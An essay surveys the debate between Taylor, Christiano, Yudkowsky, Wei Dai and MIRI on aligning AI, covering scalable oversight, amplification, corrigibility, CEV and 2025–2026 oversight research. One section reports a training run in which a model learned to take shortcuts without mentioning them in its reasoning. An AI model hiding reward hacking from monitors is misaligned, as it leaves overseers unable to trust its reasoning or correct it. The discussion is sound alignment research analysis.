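An act-based agent still needs somebody to judge its actions. Intuition 16 is that people could in principle automate a large fraction of human labour while checking only a small part of the AI's work. Taylor suggests that X units of human labour could robustly oversee something like X^(3/2) units of AI labour. Ignoring constants, 100 units of human labour would oversee 1,000 units of AI labour (10% as much human labour as AI labour), and 10,000 would oversee 1,000,000 (1%). Because people would review so few decisions, they could spend a whole day on a decision that took the AI a second.

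Taylor's example is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", which it can do only a limited number of times. In the simplest version, the learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It answers when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise a human supplies the answer. Each human answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with 1,000 candidates needs at most 999 human answers, however many cases it handles.

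Such a learner also copes with the unfamiliar scans, because it asks for help instead of guessing when rules that agree on the old machine's scans disagree on the new one's. Taylor calls KWIK learning clean but impractical. A neural network has far too many possible settings to compare in this way, and perhaps none of them is exactly right.

Intuition 17 is that this kind of oversight becomes much more powerful through bootstrapping, because humans can use other AI systems to help evaluate a decision. In ALBA, Christiano's proposal for training an aligned learner in stages, people train a weak learner, use it to help them oversee a stronger one, and repeat the process with each new learner. Taylor says nobody had found a fundamental obstruction to solving any of ALBA's subproblems, and that there was an argument that solving them would be enough to create an aligned learning system. This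 made ALBA worth pursuing under intuition 12, but it wasn't evidence that the subproblems had solutions.

By 2018 Christiano was describing a similar cycle as amplification and distillation. Amplification combines many calls to an AI into a stronger overseer, and distillation trains a new AI under that overseer. One commenter worried that an overseer could do well on average and still miss a flaw in the particular AI it had to check. Christiano planned to devote about half of the overseer's tasks to repeatedly testing the current AI. If the overseer failed 10% of the time, 10% of the tests would fail, but this wouldn't mean that the AI failed catastrophically on 10% of its inputs. He hoped this would turn good average performance into a guarantee about the worst case, though researchers still had to find a form of the test that worked.

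### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Yudkowsky replied to an FAQ about Christiano's approach with two main objections. He thought that supervised learning by gradient descent would produce a system that mostly did what its designers trained for but had "weird squiggles", unexpected failures on inputs that look normal. Image classifiers already failed this way on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. He also thought that a powerful AI would put itself in unusual situations and so encounter these failures, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

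He didn't think training in stages would help, because the first AI able to build aligned successors would already be smart enough to be dangerous. A person with an IQ of 100, he argued, couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. He also didn't expect such a complicated scheme to work after only six months of extra effort. If it were that easy, he wrote, generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to spot fakes, would have worked the first time.

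Christiano replied that, according to their inventor, GANs did work the first time, on the night he thought of them. He added that this hardly mattered, because researchers could test alignment methods on many small systems whose failures would do little harm. He compared the goal to a cryptography library that takes a lot of work to get right but then needs only larger security settings as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment scales this well at more than one in three and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

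He also planned to keep training the AI on the unusual inputs it generated. The AI wouldn't have to match a complicated target exactly, as long as it never failed in a way that people couldn't recover from. Its designers could leave a very wide safety margin around such failures. One commenter doubted that designers could separate avoiding these failures from the rest of the AI's work. If people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, many small decisions that are wrong in the same way can add up to a catastrophe.

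Yudkowsky's other objection was about *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He agreed that it probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but thought that training on human-labelled examples was very unlikely to find it. He argued that deference is unnatural for a mind, and compared it to a superintelligence believing that 51 is a prime number. Such a mind could exist, but training one would mean working against everything else it learned, and the belief would be hard to preserve as the mind became more intelligent.

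Christiano wanted to know how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on all inputs, and he wasn't relying on an AI that was corrigible in one situation to remain so in new ones. He also wanted to know whether people can combine several corrigible agents into a stronger one without introducing new, incorrigible goals. He agreed that combining them was tricky, and his best guess was that this problem accounted for half of the disagreement and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could provide a worst-case guarantee.

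### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied a method close to ALBA, in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% on average. They estimated that an overseer rated 400 points below the system it oversees would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These results don't refute ALBA, which is meant to avoid large gaps by giving the overseer AI help, but they show how much ALBA depends on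 that help.

Debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, did best in these games. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that users more often question a single model, and that judges were less accurate than in debate when a single model argued for the wrong answer half the time. Its protocol therefore ignores how persuasive the model is and accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were 10% and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass three checks one time in a thousand.

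*The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that an AI and a human can keep oversight to a minimum without losing safety guarantees if their interaction is structured in certain ways. This supports the principle behind intuition 16, but only where those conditions hold. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions an assumption behind much of the theory, that an AI's advantage over humans lies in computation. The advantage may lie at least as much in facts about the world that the AI has learned and humans haven't. An overseer can check a long calculation step by step, but this doesn't help much if the steps depend on facts the overseer doesn't know.

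Developers have little practical experience with any of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing, a gap that matters especially for bootstrapping. Companies are making the problem worse by increasingly using AI in their own research, including for safety oversight.

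Google accidentally ran a small test of a proxy for alignment. During a training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from the report: signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model went on discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change.

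An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The training raised the score on the proxy but made the behaviour worse, which is the danger in Taylor's example of gradient descent on a proxy for competence and alignment. The result also fits Christiano's advice to keep track of whether training could have optimised the evidence people rely on. Google drew a similar lesson, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

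## Where Taylor and her readers located the disagreement

Taylor found all 18 intuitions at least somewhat compelling, so she didn't simply side with one camp. She ended her post with four tentative conclusions about what to do next. In the comments, readers argued about questions her list had barely touched.

### Taylor's four conclusions

Taylor thought intuition 10 was particularly important. It concerns reasoning rules that generalise to tasks people can't easily score, and she didn't quite understand how Christiano planned to get such rules. His plans differed from MIRI's, but she called the two sides' convergence on an agent foundations approach a great deal of progress in the overall disagreement.

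She also saw a way to combine the two programmes. Theorists might find algorithms that discover good reasoning rules but are *intractable*, meaning they need far more computation than anyone has. Something like ALBA, Christiano's scheme for training a learner in stages, might then "distil" these algorithms into an aligned system that uses deep learning and is fast enough to compete. As a rough comparison, minimax would play Go perfectly if a computer could search every possible continuation. That search is too large for any computer, but a neural network can learn to estimate who would win. Taylor admitted that her picture of this plan was vague, and the plan works only if both programmes solve their open problems.

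Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about Christiano's aim of turning arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones, and pessimistic about the alternatives. If the aim was hopeless, she thought the likely reason was that it contained a kind of "universal quantifier", the "for every" of a mathematical statement. Christiano needed a way to align every kind of AI that people might build, while someone designing an aligned AI from scratch needed only one good design. If ten techniques could produce powerful AI and researchers could align only nine of them, the tenth would still be dangerous. A design made from scratch, however, would have to be able to compete with everybody else's AI.

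Taylor didn't think this was a good reason to give up on Christiano's approach. She thought that if it failed, the attempt would probably reveal a fundamental obstruction, which would be useful. But she saw the difficulty as a reason to pursue other approaches in parallel.

Finally, she concluded that narrow values, meaning what people want in the near term, should strongly inform any agent foundations research she did. MIRI was wary of the idea because it seemed vague, and problems like decision theory and ontology identification might come back once somebody made it precise. For example, an AI meant to leave people in control of their money must know what counts as control even after its understanding of people and money has changed, which is very close to the problem of ontology identification.

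Taylor expected narrow values to avoid both problems. To test this, she suggested building simple formal models of agents that have narrow values but no proper utility function. A model that behaved sensibly would weaken MIRI's objection, but the objection would look stronger if every attempt ended up needing a utility function. She wouldn't have been too surprised if the models turned out very messy and hard to formalise.

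### A false dichotomy

Kosoy called the choice between messy and principled AI a false dichotomy and doubted that the distinction meant anything. In her view, people can say they have solved alignment only if they have a mathematical theory that defines general AI and aligned AI, and proves that some specific algorithm is an aligned AI. She would also accept a precise conjecture with a lot of evidence behind it, but would settle for less only "under conditions of extreme despair". By this standard, a neural network would be as good as any other design if researchers could prove the right things about it.

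Taylor agreed that the original question now seemed like a false dichotomy, and said it wasn't obvious where the disagreement was. She now guessed that it was about whether researchers would succeed by working out how to make aligned versions of generic AI algorithms, such as deep learning and whatever people build on top of it, or by inventing their own algorithms. Either way, they would end up with an argument for why the result is aligned. She wasn't sure that this was the most important disagreement.

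The new question is more useful than the old one because it is about what researchers should do, but it depends on the idea of an "aligned version" of an algorithm. One commenter objected that nobody knew what this meant, so researchers wouldn't know whether they were succeeding until an AI turned on them. Taylor replied that if researchers failed to make the idea precise, the failure would be pretty clear, and that they could measure progress earlier by trying to formalise and solve the control problem in increasingly complex toy environments.

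Another comment described what failure might look like within ten years. Researchers would have built aligned versions of a number of algorithms, each weaker than the original because it left out some source of the original's power. They would have studied the missing sources and tried again several times with the same result, and they would have good reasons to think the process would never end. This would be almost as useful as a fundamental obstruction.

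### How much help people need with their own values

Wei Dai saw Christiano and MIRI disagreeing on two questions, and he was more pessimistic than either on both. One was whether aligned AI could keep up with unaligned AI. Christiano was trying to match unaligned AI with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI, as Wei Dai understood it, was trying to beat unaligned AI before it could rapidly improve itself. He added that Soares might be aiming higher only out of pessimism about what would happen if aligned AI merely kept pace.

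Taylor's list had largely left out the other axis, which Wei Dai called *metaphilosophical paternalism*. It concerns how much outside support and correction people need before anyone can expect them to work out what they really value. To do that, they would have to solve the philosophical problems their values depend on, including which beings are conscious and how to compare futures with different numbers of people.

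Wei Dai thought MIRI's position was that people need a lot of help, and that providing it is hard but unlikely to block progress. He cited coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, as evidence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines this goal as doing what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would agree.

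Christiano seemed to think that people need less help. In 2012 he had imagined putting a person in a fairly benign simulated environment to think. According to Wei Dai, Christiano's proposals by 2017 left people in a very hostile environment, where they had to deal under time pressure with possibly manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs.

Wei Dai thought both positions were too optimistic because people know almost nothing about *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical progress is and how people make it. People's views tend to diverge when nobody can check ideas by experiment or proof, as happens in politics and religion. He expected it to take many decades to understand philosophy well enough for something like CEV, even after somebody found a workable approach. For example, researchers were still confused about what priors are many decades after the idea appeared.

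Wei Dai asked how an AI could be benign if it let other AIs talk its user into false philosophical conclusions. Christiano didn't think an AI had to prevent this to be benign. He compared it to a window, which is benign even though it won't protect anyone from sights that drive them crazy. He used "malign" only for a system that actively optimises for something bad. A benign AI could still harm people's thinking through incompetence, which he considered a separate problem. He hoped that a benign AI would let its users put off difficult questions until they wanted to face them.

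### A secure box for a hundred years

To find out which part of the problem worried Wei Dai, Taylor described a simple plan. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, then acquires as much power as possible while keeping the box intact. After 100 years it asks the people what to do next. They don't need to know their true values by then, because they can settle some questions and leave the rest for another 100 years. She acknowledged obvious flaws, including that only the people in the box survive. She asked whether designing this AI would require any metaphilosophy, and whether the AI would be much less efficient than a paperclip maximiser.

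Wei Dai thought that 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically competent people might give a reasonable answer. But everyone left out would probably support a rival AI project, so this one would start with a small share of the world's power. The people in the box would also have to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, including hard ones nobody had thought of yet, without misusing enormous power in the meantime. He asked how many people would vote to go back into the box if they still hadn't found the answers after 100 years.

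Christiano set a much lower bar. He thought even a single person with a day to think would be enough, and more people and more time would only improve the result, as long as they could find ways to become smarter while preserving their values. The box could grow into a small city and then a small country, so living in it needn't be a great sacrifice. Wei Dai replied that he hadn't imagined the box would contain enough industry for people to enhance their minds. Much of this exchange therefore depended on what the box contained, and both men eventually dropped the example.

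A third commenter pointed to the final step, in which people tell the AI what to do. If they made real philosophical progress in 100 years, they might want to give instructions using ideas that the AI's designers had never understood, and an AI built without those ideas might be unable to follow the instructions.

They also disagreed about whether the AI could keep the box secure. Wei Dai expected other AIs to attack it, perhaps by sneaking in a manipulative message, and thought they would need to succeed only once. Christiano said protecting the box should be no harder than protecting the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on any messages. Wei Dai replied that an AI can copy itself, spread across many locations and redesign its software, while a box of people can't. Christiano granted that this could matter over an infinitely long future. But he thought an AI could protect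 the people in the same ways once it could run emulations of them, so the extra risk would last only until then.

Wei Dai expected AIs to merge with one another, because a merged AI wastes less effort and can overpower those that stay separate. An AI that had to wait for its humans might merge on bad terms or be left behind. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful AIs could jointly create an agent to secure control over the future, then flip a coin to decide whose values it would serve.

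Wei Dai answered that a coin flip can be a terrible deal for one side. Suppose A and B each hold half of all resources, and the winner will get 99% and the loser 1%. If A's utility is proportional to its resources, A values the gamble as much as its current half. If B's utility is logarithmic in its resources, B values the gamble only about as much as a guaranteed 10%. So B shouldn't agree, and even just making the coin flip the fallback would give A much more bargaining power.

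Christiano replied that the fallback was already something like a coin flip, because an AI that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has either lost everything or can win a war. Wei Dai gave a counterexample in which three AIs each hold a third of the universe and any war is a stalemate unless two of them join forces. Christiano didn't pursue it. He said he was looking for arguments that a particular problem was serious enough to work on, while Wei Dai was looking for an argument that no such problem would be serious. They kept talking past each other largely because Wei Dai gave a lot of weight to any unanswered worry, while Christiano gave it none until somebody had shown that it was likely to be serious.

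### Whether later hurdles make alignment less valuable

Christiano then argued that his work would be valuable even if Wei Dai was right about philosophy. He compared hard philosophical problems to destructive technologies, arguing that either could ruin the future after people had solved alignment, unless they had learned to coordinate well enough to stop anyone from acting recklessly.

In his rough model, P₁ is the probability that people coordinate before someone builds AI that would be catastrophic without alignment. P₂ is the probability that they coordinate before the next hurdle. If there is no later hurdle, solving alignment is worth 1 − P₁, because it saves the future in every case where people would have coordinated too late. If there is one, solving alignment is worth only P₂ − P₁, because it helps only when people coordinate between the two deadlines. With P₁ at 0.2 and P₂ at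 0.6, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

Christiano claimed that later hurdles would reduce the value by at most half. In other words, he thought that if people hadn't coordinated before dangerous AI, they would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next catastrophe. He expected the effect of Wei Dai's argument to be much smaller, since both men already expected destructive technologies, so adding philosophical problems would mostly change when the next hurdle came.

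Wei Dai replied that an even chance "seems really high". Christiano had argued elsewhere only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helped them create destructive technology, and Wei Dai didn't see how the estimate followed from that. The estimate matters because the value of solving alignment would fall from 0.8 to 0.1 if P₂ were 0.3 instead of 0.6.

His other reply was that the comparison with technology fails. Nearly every AI, aligned or not, has a reason to cooperate in preventing a technology that would destroy everything. But only aligned AIs have to wait while slow humans decide how an AI can safely merge or improve itself. Unaligned AIs would refuse to join a pact to wait and would use the delay to get ahead. Another commenter answered that unaligned AIs might have complicated values of their own to work out. That is possible, but an AI with a simple goal wouldn't have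 this problem, and a single such AI could gain the advantage Wei Dai described.

### CEV or a more limited first AI

Wei Dai had written as if MIRI planned to give its first superintelligent AI the goal of CEV. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had become more optimistic about starting with an AI for limited tasks, and that Soares probably had too. Wei Dai said he had noticed this change and then forgotten it. He thought he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had supposed if the plan was to gain time and then work on CEV at leisure.

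A late comment put the case more strongly: "please don't attempt to implement CEV with your first transhuman intelligence". The commenter wanted to build the minimum AI system that could stabilise the world's strategic situation, then use the extra time to decide what to do with the future. On this plan, it didn't matter yet whether CEV was as hard as Wei Dai feared. The commenter also agreed with Wei Dai that people should pursue other approaches to AI risk.

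Arbital likewise describes CEV as too complicated for the first AI anyone builds. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* gives MIRI's more general reason for starting small. Every extra capability that developers have to align makes the task harder and adds ways to fail, so they should aim for the least capable system that will do the job.

This plan makes philosophy less urgent, but it gives enormous power to whoever controls the limited AI. The issue came up again in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). One commenter thought that a small group using AI to stop everyone else would become a kind of world government and be greatly tempted to go further. The commenter preferred to work out the theory of CEV before anyone built such an AI. The reply was that CEV would almost certainly not be ready in time, and that a limited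 AI would at least give people the option of waiting.

Soares also answered this worry in 2022. He agreed that no small group should decide how the long-term future goes, and thought such a group should end the immediate danger and then pass that decision to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He didn't think designing that process was especially tricky, and he guessed that applying CEV to him alone would give much the same result as applying it to all of humanity. A commenter objected that people's values would not all converge after reflection, so any process would favour some values over others. This was close to Wei Dai's old complaint, and it matters because buying time solves the problem only if people can use the time well.

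The older idea of rushing to build a friendly AI first may also have done harm. A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform* thought it probably still influenced the heads of some AI companies and was fuelling the race between them.

### Later versions of the disagreement

According to a later comment on Christiano's research, the main disagreement was over how hard it would be to overcome the central difficulties using the machine learning tools of about 2018. This was close to Taylor's revised guess. Yudkowsky based his warning on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced minds with many other goals. According to the comment, Christiano also thought it was important to keep AI training from going the same way, but he expected this to be much easier.

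According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise in 2019. The disagreements listed in *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, include whether act-based agents would stay as they were or turn into agents with long-term goals, and why, if Christiano's training scheme could work, researchers couldn't stop partway and switch to emulating human brains or to building an aligned AI by something like MIRI's methods. The page's author found the debates frustrating because people relied on very few examples, mainly AlphaGo and the differences between humans and chimpanzees. The remaining disagreement was often a difference in intuition, which outsiders could do little to resolve.

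In late 2021 MIRI published a long series of written conversations in which Yudkowsky and Soares debated with Christiano and other researchers. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mainly about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. This matters for Christiano's method because researchers can practise on systems almost as capable as the first dangerous ones if progress is gradual, but their experience with weaker systems might be of little use after an abrupt jump.

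How much time was left also mattered more by then. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a September 2021 chat, opens with Soares's estimate of an 85% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. If Wei Dai was right that metaphilosophy needed many decades, it probably wouldn't be ready in time.

In 2022 Christiano responded to an essay by Yudkowsky on why AI was likely to kill everyone. He agreed that AI systems able to permanently disempower humanity could arrive soon, perhaps without a clear warning, and that many alignment projects weren't addressing the main difficulties. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from failures in weaker systems before they faced a system that had to work the first time. He also rejected the idea that safety required a single decisive act by an aligned AI, because aligned systems could reduce the danger in less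 dramatic ways, including by helping with alignment research.

Yudkowsky's standard in his essay was much less demanding than Kosoy's. He would accept a powerful AI that completed one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't require provable alignment or an exact match with human values. By then, he and Christiano were arguing mostly about whether current techniques could meet even a low standard.

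Wei Dai was still concerned about philosophy. He later wrote that he thought philosophical problems were so hard that he had called for something like a pause in AI development and publicly admitted serious problems with his own proposed solutions to some of them. He had rarely seen academic philosophers do either.
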